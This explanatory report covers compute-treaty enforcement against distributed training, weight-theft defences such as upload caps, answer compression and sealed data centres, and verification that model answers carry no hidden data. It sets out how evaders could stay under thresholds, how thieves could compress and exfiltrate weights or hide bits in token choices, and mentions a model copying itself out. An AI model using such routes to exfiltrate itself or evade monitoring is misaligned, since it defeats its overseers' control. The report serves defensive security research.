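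Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. It beat Llama on two of seven tests, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (67.1 per cent against 65.6), and lost on five. It needed about half as many tokens but had the benefit of newer data, and Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not controlled. Their results also suggest that training over the internet is hard. Psyche Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights trained over the internet by a different method, did no better than guessing on MMLU in the version they tested.

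Covenant-72B's training run had chokepoints even though no single party owned the hardware. All the contributors exchanged their updates through one company's online storage service, Cloudflare R2, so a government could have tried to stop the run through Cloudflare. A validator also decided whose updates to use.

*Agora* (2026) describes the Pluralis-8B run, which split the model itself across the participants. Each held only some of the layers, so no participant ever had the complete weights. The training error stayed close to that of a comparison run in one place, although participants' machines kept failing during the 40-day run. The run was nearly 20 times smaller than Covenant-72B, but it comes closest to what regulators fear, because most of the hardware was consumer GPUs, which Sastry and colleagues would leave unregulated.

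These runs help to check the figures behind interconnect limits. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart assumed that low-communication training could cut traffic 10,000-fold. Measured against their baseline of 16-bit gradients sent at every step, the Covenant-72B run cut traffic about 2,200-fold. The reduction they allowed for is still larger, but by less than a factor of five.

### Can slowly connected chips go unmonitored?

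A treaty that limited training would be much easier to enforce if inspectors could ignore small groups of chips with ordinary internet connections. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to find out whether they could. It tests a treaty that Scher and others at MIRI proposed in 2025, which would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The simulator models a rich developer who tries to evade the treaty by keeping every site at or below that threshold and connecting the sites at 100 megabits per second, about a third of the average American household's download speed.

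The developer has up to two years, a limit based on an argument about when a longer run stops being worthwhile. If chips, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms and a bigger budget will finish a better model first. At today's rates of improvement, no run should last more than about four and a half months. A treaty that slowed the improvements would raise the limit to about 740 days, making long secret runs more attractive.

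| Run | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the proposed treaty's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the size of Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup>, California's threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

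The second column of operations is lower for the big runs because small sites have little memory. The developer has to train a model that is too small for the computing available, using far more text than is efficient. In the largest scenario, the model has 180 billion weights and is trained on 51 times the ideal amount of text per weight.

The quality figures don't quite support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can match current frontier models. By those figures, the $3.8 billion run matches the estimated computing for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and reaches a third of GPT-5's. Rahman considers the figures too pessimistic for moderate overtraining, since developers often overtrain on purpose to get a small model that is cheap to run, but overtraining by a factor of 51 is not moderate.

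The results for large runs are also the least certain. The formulas come from experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion weights, and Rahman extrapolates them to up to 250 times more groups. With more cautious values for one kind of compression, the quality-adjusted result for about 2,000 sites falls by half. The simulation also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of fresh text and that nobody informs on the project for two years. Rahman finds that even six-month runs would comfortably exceed the thresholds.

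Chokepoint controls clearly could not enforce a training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run that size needs two sites and $1.6 million, which is within reach of a small company, and Covenant-72B was trained publicly with about half that much compute. Whether the controls could enforce a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP depends on whether anyone could quietly collect about 75,000 H100s, roughly a ninth of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suspected that inspectors might need to monitor fairly small data centres, and they preferred tracking chips to searching for buildings.

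### What follows for bandwidth limits

Rahman dismisses bandwidth caps as a countermeasure, which seems to contradict the case for interconnect limits. The caps Rahman has in mind would apply to everybody's internet connection, and governments could hardly slow down whole cities to catch a few hidden sites. Inside a declared data centre, a verifier can set the limit. Rahman's own figures suggest that a low one would work well there:

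| Connection | Cost of a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | $13 million |
| 100 megabits per second | $31 million |
| 30 megabits per second | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | $2.8 billion |

The cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested equals 8 megabits per second, just below the slowest links in this table, where training is most expensive. Lucid Computing's proposed cap equals a gigabit per second, at the fast end, where training is cheapest. The comparison is rough, since a pod in a data centre may hold more chips than Rahman's sites do, but it favours the lower caps.

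Rahman recommends registering chips and checking their locations to deal with undeclared sites. Distributed training wastes computing power, so a violator needs more chips than an ordinary developer, which makes them harder to hide. A second proposal would make owners register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, whatever its speed. This would raise the cost of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run by about half, and developers would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

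More sites need more staff, any of whom might reveal the training. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate had passed by the time Rahman wrote, would pay people who report chip smuggling, and Rahman wants a similar reward for reporting secret training. Rewards work well against companies but poorly against a foreign state, whose employees are hard to reach. Rahman rates no measure against states, including short-notice inspections, better than "medium".

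### Two kinds of efficiency

The other trend reduces the computing that a given ability requires. The number of operations needed to *train* a model to a given level is easily confused with the price of *running* a model at that level. The first matters for compute thresholds and for how many chips a violator needs. The second determines how many people can afford to use the ability once someone has created it.

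Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly by ten times or more. Better algorithms and better training data both contribute. Other estimates fall on either side of this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three of about three- to fourfold a year. The highest estimate comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the model that has reached each level of ability with the least computing so far. This measures how fast followers catch up. Followers can use published methods and distil stronger models, advantages that pioneers lack, so the figure is weaker evidence of how quickly pioneers become more efficient.

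*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of running models to reach a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75 per cent score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold on the average trend. The cheaper answers came from a different, newer model, so a thief who stole the old one's weights would not get the whole saving.

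The two figures are connected because a developer can make up for less training by using more computing when the model runs, for example by letting it try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability which takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training when the model answers in one go might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model can reason at length or make repeated attempts. This substitution becomes more attractive as running a model gets cheaper, but none of the thresholds Ansari reviews counts the computing spent on answers.

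### Do chokepoints expire?

Suppose that training efficiency triples every year. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>

in three years. In just under five years it will need no more than Covenant-72B did. The two trends also reinforce each other. Rahman's distributed run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs $3.8 billion in hardware, but one worth 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> costs $6.3 million. If the gains carry over to distributed training, an ability that only a state or a giant company could train in secret today will be affordable for a medium-sized business three years from now. On this view, controls on large clusters expire.

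In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that greater efficiency has two effects. It lets more people reach a given ability (the access effect), but it also lets everyone get more from the chips they already have (the performance effect). A company with 100 times as many chips as its rival still has 100 times the effective computing power after both become three times more efficient. It will therefore usually reach a new ability first, which gives society some warning before the ability spreads.

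There is some evidence that large owners gain even more than this. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the biggest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that some improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, a technique might make a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> four times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, a calculation that divides by three every year overstates how much small developers gain.

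This reply, like the similar one from Sastry and colleagues, is about who leads, and it doesn't help against a fixed ability such as designing a pathogen. Pilz, Heim and Brown say that governments should prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available. How much the leader's head start helps then depends on whether somebody uses it, for instance to stockpile vaccines or tighten the screening of DNA orders.

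### How much time a control buys

If a control limits a rival to 1/*k* of the leader's computing and efficiency grows by a factor of *r* each year, the rival reaches the leader's present ability after log *k* ÷ log *r* years, which gives an estimate of the head start.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Operations needed in three years for what takes 10<sup>26</sup> today | Delay for a rival with a tenth of the computing | With a hundredth |
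|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption under a treaty) | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI's estimate for followers) | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 7 months | 13 months |

The last row is hard to believe over three years, though it may describe the first months after a breakthrough. All these delays are shorter if the rival also buys more chips. With threefold yearly gains and a stock of chips that doubles every year, a rival that starts with a tenth of the computing is delayed by 15 months.

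Tightening the supply of chips further has diminishing returns, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the gap in computing. Cutting a rival from a tenth to a hundredth of the leader's computing doubles the delay, while slowing efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year nearly triples it. This is why the treaty that Rahman tested would try to restrain research on algorithms as well as hardware.

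### Thresholds that stand still

Compute thresholds in law are fixed numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Both laws rely on developers to report their own compute figures.

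As companies buy more chips, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Rahman cites an Epoch AI count from 2025 of over 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale, which is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Efficiency gains also let models with the abilities that originally justified the threshold fall below it. Changing the threshold can fix only one of these problems at a time. Some researchers want the EU to raise it to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it regularly, which would keep the rules focused on the leading companies. To keep covering the same abilities, the EU would have to lower it. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold would need to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> after three years. The rules would then apply to a run like Covenant-72B, which had at least 70 contributors and no obvious person to fine.

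Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, and add rules for how companies deploy them. This approach suits a threshold that rises as frontier models advance. Other defences would have to deal with older abilities, because a regulator can't test a model it doesn't know about.

The same arithmetic applies to controls that take years to build. Ansari cites estimates that locks built into chips would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now would take between 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> by then. Contributors to Pluralis-8B exceeded the lower figure in 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs. Locks that arrive in the 2030s could still govern the largest training runs of that decade, but they would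 come too late to contain the abilities that the largest runs can produce today.

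## Limiting how much data can leave a data centre

Egress limits make a finished model harder to steal, because copying its weights out of a data centre takes days or months instead of minutes. Limits on chips, links and training runs make it harder to create a powerful model, but they don't prevent the theft of one that already exists.

### Large weights and small answers

A leading model's weights take up terabytes, far more than the emails or source code that spies usually steal, which can be copied in seconds. An answer to a customer takes only a few kilobytes. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed using this difference to protect the weights, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. A company would cap the data leaving its data centre at close to what its customers' answers need. Even an intruder who had taken over every server in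 the building couldn't send the weights out faster than the limit allowed. The same would be true of a model that tried to copy itself to another computer, a danger Greenblatt also had in mind.

The protection comes down to one formula:

time to steal = size of the weights ÷ (daily limit × share of the limit the thief can use)

Stealing 1 TB of weights takes 100 days if the data centre limits outgoing data to 100 GB a day and the thief can use a tenth of that.

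The share of the limit that a thief could use is hard to estimate. A thief who used all of it would cut off every customer, and somebody would soon notice. A careful thief has to leave room for the answers sent to customers or hide stolen data inside them. But a speed limit must be high enough for the busiest hour of the day, so some capacity is unused at other times. If the busiest hour needs twice the average, half of each day's capacity is spare, and a thief could use it without delaying any answers. A second limit on the total data sent each day would remove most of that spare capacity.

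Slowing the theft of model weights helps only if someone is trying to detect it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. If *p* is 5 per cent, a one-day theft succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a 33-day theft 18 per cent of the time, and a 100-day theft less than 1 per cent of the time. In practice, *p* also depends on how fast the thief works, because working faster leaves more traces.

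### Why the cap belongs at the building

A government might prefer to watch for stolen weights on the public internet, where it could cover every company at once. The arithmetic is against it. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and on a line that carries 100 gigabits per second it takes:

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second = 80 seconds

The network company that carries the data sees only encrypted bytes, which look much like a backup or a film. A thief can also split the file among many lines and destinations. Even a single 100-megabit-per-second connection can upload 1 TB in about 22 hours.

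A speed limit on everybody's internet connection would be as impractical against theft as against hidden training. To make stealing 1 TB take a year, a government would have to cap each connection at about 250 kilobits per second, which is too slow for a good video call. A thief with 100 connections would still finish in under four days.

Inside the data centre, the owner knows what each cable should carry and can set a low limit without slowing down anyone else. There is no comparable chokepoint once the model weights have left the building.

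### From hours to days

The time a cap adds to a theft of model weights depends on how much text the company has to send. Rough estimates from 2026 put OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day and the weights of a frontier model at about 1 TB. If a single line were capped at just enough capacity to carry all that text, a thief who could use the full capacity would need about a day to copy out the weights.

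Both numbers are uncertain. Other estimates from 2026 range from 1 to 10 TB, both for a model's weights and for the text that one data centre sends each day.

| | 1 TB of text a day | 10 TB of text a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 10 TB of weights | 10 days | 1 day |

The estimates for text start from the token totals that companies announce. Google, for example, was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month by July 2025. Most of these were probably input, which enters the data centre and doesn't count towards the limit. If a tenth was output, at two bytes a token, all of Google's data centres together produced about 7 TB of text a day. Use has grown a great deal since then.

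A company can slow the theft of a model's weights by spreading its customers over more buildings. With ten buildings, each needs only a tenth of the original limit on outgoing data, so a thief who breaks into one needs ten times as long to copy the weights. But the company must then guard a copy of the weights in each building, and a thief who got into all ten could take a different tenth from each.

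Greenblatt expected favourable numbers for an economic reason. To get the most capable model for a given training cost, a company trains on about 20 tokens per weight. If customers then wanted vastly more tokens than that, the company would usually do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt concluded that the best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights, though the total could be a few orders of magnitude higher. The argument doesn't cover cheaper models, which companies design for heavy use and which generate far more text relative to their size.

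Greenblatt imagined a GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that wrote a short book for every person on Earth, or 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens in total. With very good compression, at 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up about 10 TB, a tenth as much as the weights. The leading models of 2026 are probably much smaller. Lucid Computing's estimate of about 6 trillion weights gives 6 TB at one byte each. But companies also send less text than Greenblatt imagined. At 1 TB of uncompressed text a day, OpenAI would take more than four years to write those books. With a limit of 1 TB a day, stealing a 6 TB model would take at least six days. Compressing the answers to 0.1 bits per token would allow a lower limit, under which the theft would take more than two and a half years. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how far a company can compress its answers.

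Limiting outgoing data also works best for text. A 1 MB image takes up as much data as 500,000 text tokens at two bytes each, and video is larger still. A company that wanted a tight limit for its best model would probably have to generate images and video on separate systems.

### Sending only what a weaker model can't predict

Greenblatt would divide the service between two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model. The outer one communicates with customers and holds a weaker model whose theft would do little harm, such as one that anybody can download. The inner data centre also has a copy of the weaker model.

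When a question comes in, the strong model writes an answer. The weaker model then goes through that answer and works out, before each token, how likely every possible next token is. A method called arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to shorten the text. If the weaker model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the token costs about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits:

- probability 1/2 costs 1 bit
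- probability 1/1,000 costs about 10 bits
- without any prediction, each token costs about 17 bits

The outer data centre runs the same weaker model, makes the same predictions and uses the bits it receives to rebuild the answer exactly. Predictable words take almost no bits to send, so most of the data crossing the boundary encodes the parts of the strong model's answer that the weaker model predicts poorly.

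Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger tested this on small models and got below 1 bit per token. Reaching 0.1 bits per token looked unlikely unless developers also trained the strong model to write answers that the weaker one could predict.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured compression on real conversations between people and chatbots in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the predictor, the answers shrank to 0.18 of their original size. They then sorted the conversations by topic and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added numbers, for each of ten topics. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. A program that chose the adapter from the customer's question alone did almost as well, at 0.10. The ratio fell most for conversations about code, from 0.28 to 0.10.

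These methods are lossless, so the customer gets the strong model's exact words. Rinberg and colleagues also asked the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition mathematics problems, this cut the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, and to 0.034 when they chose the most compressible of ten attempts. The rewritten answers were about a quarter as long but were harder for the weaker model to predict, so the ratio fell by only about half. Accuracy stayed within a few percentage points. The researchers did not test whether the shorter answers were clear or complete, which matters to a customer who wants an explanation.

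If the company lowers its limit in step with the compression, the one-day theft in the earlier example takes longer:

| How answers leave | Size compared with the original | Time to steal 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 1 day |
| Lossless, general predictor | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
| Lossless, with adapters | 0.09 | 11 days |
| Rewritten briefly | About 0.03 | 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, when they are enough | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 8 months to 4.6 years |

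The table assumes 1 TB of text a day and a thief who uses the whole limit. The ratios come from conversations in the lossless rows and mostly from mathematics, science and code in the last two, so a real service might do better or worse.

Both copies of the weaker model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, but different chips round numbers slightly differently, and one mismatch can garble the rest of an answer. Customers also expect to see words as the model writes them, but if each answer left in many small pieces, the addressing information would take up far more room than the text. Greenblatt suggests sending pieces of about 128 answers together, ten tokens from each, using a purpose-built protocol.

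### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method in the study resembles the game of twenty questions. The small model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, first tries to solve a problem by itself. It then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones. Only the ten answers leave the building, at one bit each, compared with about 18,000 bits for a typical full answer to a competition mathematics problem.

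Rinberg and colleagues tried this on problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right. After the ten answers, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems in the easier sets and 7 to 38 per cent in the harder ones.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers showed Opus the correct solution while it answered, which no company could do for a customer's question. Haiku improved almost as much when it answered its own questions. On Python programming problems, it solved 38 per cent with Opus's answers and 36 per cent with its own. On competition mathematics, it solved fewer problems with Opus's help (7 per cent) than without it (11 per cent). In 31 per cent of the successes, Opus had answered yes to every question. Much of the improvement seems to come from giving Haiku longer to think, which requires no outgoing data.

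Better questions would help, since Haiku solved 52 per cent of the programming problems when Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers. In a real service, though, those questions would also have to leave the data centre, because Haiku could not have produced them. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

The researchers would use the method only where it works and otherwise send a rewritten or lossless answer. These longer answers would make up nearly all the traffic. If ten bits were enough for half the answers and the rest left in rewritten form, the average compression ratio would be about 0.015, and stealing 1 TB would take about two months rather than years. For the next few years, lossless compression and brief rewriting seem more dependable ways to lower a limit.

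### One entrance and a few cables

A software limit can fail if someone compromises the computer that enforces it. Greenblatt therefore designed a building to support the limit, with thick concrete walls, metal shielding that blocks radio signals, and a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables.

The outgoing cable is physically unable to carry data quickly. A link limited to 10 megabits per second, for example, can carry 108 GB a day. Even if every alarm failed, a thief with complete control of it would need more than nine days to take 1 TB and about eight weeks to take 6 TB. Optical splitters send a copy of the light in the cable to several independent meters, which count the data. The company could buy the meters from different manufacturers so that a hidden flaw in one would not affect the others. Each meter would have its own display and no internet connection, and guards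 would read it in person.

A data centre takes in much more data than it sends out. The incoming data includes customers' questions, software and documents, and one-way links can carry most of it. Such a link has a light source at the outer end and only a detector at the inner end, so nothing can travel back along it. RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres relies on these links, and RAND believes companies could build such sites now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security and emergency response, where users can tolerate the restrictions.

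In Greenblatt's design, only people and the data on the outgoing cable leave the building, so broken drives would have to stay inside. Guards search staff with metal detectors and X-ray machines as they leave, and staff work in groups of five, watching one another. A determined insider might still get a non-metallic storage device past the guards, but that would be much harder than sending a file.

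An intruder might also send data out through unintended channels, such as radio waves, power use or the timing of permitted messages. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a harder case, in which the verifier does not trust the hardware in the data centre. It proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 per cent of the cluster's price. If that is right, the main drawback of a sealed building is the inconvenience to the people who work there.

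Greenblatt, who is not a security specialist, estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that upload limits could fairly cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60 per cent chance that compression and upload limits would be a useful line of defence even if they could not guarantee this.

### What companies and standards bodies have done

Anthropic has limited outgoing data since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and introduced more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes most of these controls as established practice, but calls the "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls more unusual and experimental. Systems that detect unusual traffic can block it. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing the model's weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which implies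 that they were not yet that low. The report gives no figure for the limit.

To set a limit, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. This made intruders easier to detect, a benefit that Greenblatt's proposal had not mentioned. The company said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. The controls were meant to stop theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. Anthropic explicitly excluded states that target the company in particular and insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

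Two Anthropic employees co-wrote the 2026 compression study, which presents tighter egress limits as a use for its methods. In November 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cited Anthropic as an example of a company that limits egress. It also recommended blocking any message from leaving an inference server unless it answers a request from outside.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further, with a physical cap on the data leaving each weight enclave. The cap would still work if every other defence failed, and software limits and monitoring would add further protection. The network around the enclaves is air-gapped, so this design could not serve the public. Its main purpose is to protect a company that uses its best models to automate its own AI research, when those models may be worth more used internally than sold.

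Automated research produces a lot of text, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep most of it inside the enclave. The company could delete the model's reasoning and send out only the conclusion. It could move programs that need a lot of data into the enclave. Or the strong model could send out a short plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would turn into code. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and their draft does not yet specify how large the cap should be.

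Official guidance is much less detailed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) mentions in one sentence that some high-security sites can limit the data rate in and out. It gives no numbers and leaves the building itself to a separate project. It also says that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) similarly found that none of the most widely used security standards was designed for AI training. Companies therefore have to write their own rules, and customers and governments have no common test for judging those rules.

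### Smaller weights and small secrets

Thieves can also compress data. Brown and colleagues estimate that they could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. At those ratios, a model with 6 trillion weights would take between one day and one week to copy over the 10-megabit link, instead of about eight weeks. The working models in their tests had at most 7 billion weights, so nobody knows whether the largest models would keep their quality as well when compressed this much. Still, a company that sets its limit by the size of the file on its servers may overestimate its protection several times over.

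Greenblatt suggests that the servers regularly rearrange a model's internal parts without changing its answers, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues prefer to hide an identifying mark in the weights. The mark is cheap and fairly hard to remove, but it only helps the owner prove a theft afterwards.

A cap protects only large files. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight and would cross the 10-megabit link in about three hours. A 200 MB LoRA adapter, which might contain everything a company added to a public model, would take less than three minutes. The training methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about fit in a few pages. An encryption key is smaller still, so if an encrypted copy of the weights exists outside the building, a thief only needs to steal the key.

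Rinberg and colleagues propose several layers of protection, with the strictest limit for the most capable model and looser limits for weaker models. This makes sense if danger rises steadily with capability, but the layers add little if every model above a certain level is extremely dangerous, because all of those models then need the strictest limit.

### Weights that have to move

AI companies themselves need to send weights out of a data centre, because they train a model in one place, run it in many others and release new versions often. They also save regular checkpoints during long training runs. These are copies of the weights from which training can resume after a failure, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that each one is also a portable copy of the model. Under the 10-megabit-per-second limit, sending one 6 TB version to another site would take about eight weeks.

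Inference sites are easier to protect than training sites because they only need to receive weights, which a one-way link can deliver, while training sites have to send them. Greenblatt would have the finished model carried out physically, under guard, and Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the cap. They also mention a speculative idea for training across several sites, which is to carry updates between buildings once a day. Large companies, however, are linking their sites more closely. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre so that they can train together almost in real time. A company that adopts a strict cap may have to give up this kind of training, or leave a fast link open between sites and defend both ends.

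Insiders could also carry data out on drives, since one that fits in a pocket can hold several terabytes. Someone who can open a server may be able to copy the weights without using the network. Thiergart and colleagues want at least two authorised people present at all times in the secure area, and two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. This is harder to control in rented buildings. Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic requires these partners to apply equivalent security controls, but the partners employ the staff and own the cables.

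### Using the model where it is

An intruder may not need to remove the weights from the data centre. Someone who controls the servers can query the model there, without the usual filters or monitoring, and send out only the answers. A few kilobytes could contain a working cyberattack or the missing step in a weapon design. Better compression increases this risk because the methods that shrink customers' answers also let an intruder send more information within a given limit, as Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge. An intruder could also use the answers to train another model, a technique called distillation.

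Greenblatt considers this kind of misuse serious but probably much less harmful than theft. The owner can end it by finding the intruder and shutting off access, whereas a thief with the weights can run the model indefinitely on other chips. The intruder also has to use the owner's chips, so a company that accounts for all its computing might notice the misuse.

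## Checking that a model's answers carry no hidden data

An AI service has to send answers out, so its owner can cap this traffic but cannot block it entirely. A thief who controlled the server could hide data in the wording of answers that still read normally. A method called inference verification limits how much data can be hidden this way. It works because a model has much less freedom in its choice of words than it appears to have.

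### Replaying an answer from its seed

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, and the server picks a token partly by chance. The chance comes from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same random numbers. In the most common method, the software adds a random number to each token's score and takes the highest total:

next token = the one with the highest (score + *T* × random number)

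The temperature, *T*, sets how much chance affects the choice of each token. Anyone who knows the model, the question, the settings and the seed can work out which token the server should have sent.

Roy Rinberg, who also led the compression study, and four co-authors turned this into a defence in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025). It has four steps:

1. The server commits to a random seed for each request before it writes the answer.
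2. A separate gateway logs the request, the seed, the model version and the answer that went out.
3. An isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model replays a random sample of the logged requests.
4. It compares each token in the answer with the one the seed prescribes, and security staff look into large discrepancies.

The checking machine feeds the question and the logged answer through the model together and checks each token in the context that the customer saw. If it wrote the answer again from scratch, one harmless difference early on would change everything after it. Checking is also faster than writing, because a server normally has to produce tokens one at a time, while the checking machine already has the whole text and can process it all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion study with several of the same authors, puts the throughput of checking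 at three to five times that of writing answers.

### Why honest answers don't match exactly

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

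AI chips keep more digits than this, but they split each long sum into parts, calculate the parts at the same time and then combine them. The split depends on the chip model, the software and the number of requests the server is handling together. That number changes with the load on the service, and the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies this variation as the main reason why the same question gets different answers.

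These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token the model picks, but they can when two tokens have almost the same score. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched on replay, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three candidates. The effect on a whole answer can still be large. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.

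Rinberg and co-authors asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers branched at about 5 per cent of positions. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machines with no other users, only 0.2 per cent of positions branched.

### How much could still get out

If the checking machine accepts only one token at some position, that position can't hide anything. If it accepts two, the position can hide at most one bit. In general, the most an answer can hide is the sum over all positions of

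log<sub>2</sub>(number of tokens the checking machine would accept)

Suppose that 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. A server could then hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if it could send any token. The check must allow for rounding differences between honest servers, so it cannot detect data hidden within those differences. A stricter check would leave less room for hidden data but would also reject more honest answers.

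Rinberg and co-authors measured this limit on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden data could take up less than 0.5 per cent of the channel, while the check wrongly flagged fewer than 0.01 per cent of honest tokens. For a service that sends 1 TB of text a day, that is less than 5 GB of hidden data a day, so stealing 1 TB of weights would take over 200 days instead of about one.

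The 200-day estimate assumes a worst case for the defender in most respects, since the thief knows the seed and an accomplice outside has a copy of the model's probabilities. But a delay that long is not guaranteed. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker could double the amount of hidden data, which would reduce the delay to about 100 days. If Brown and colleagues are right that weights can shrink 16- to 100-fold, compressing them first would cut the 200 days to between two and 13.

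Combining this defence with compression of customers' answers does not multiply their benefits, because this defence limits the hidden data per token, and compression does not change that limit.

### What the company has to trust

The defence assumes that the thief controls the server that writes the answers but not the systems around it.

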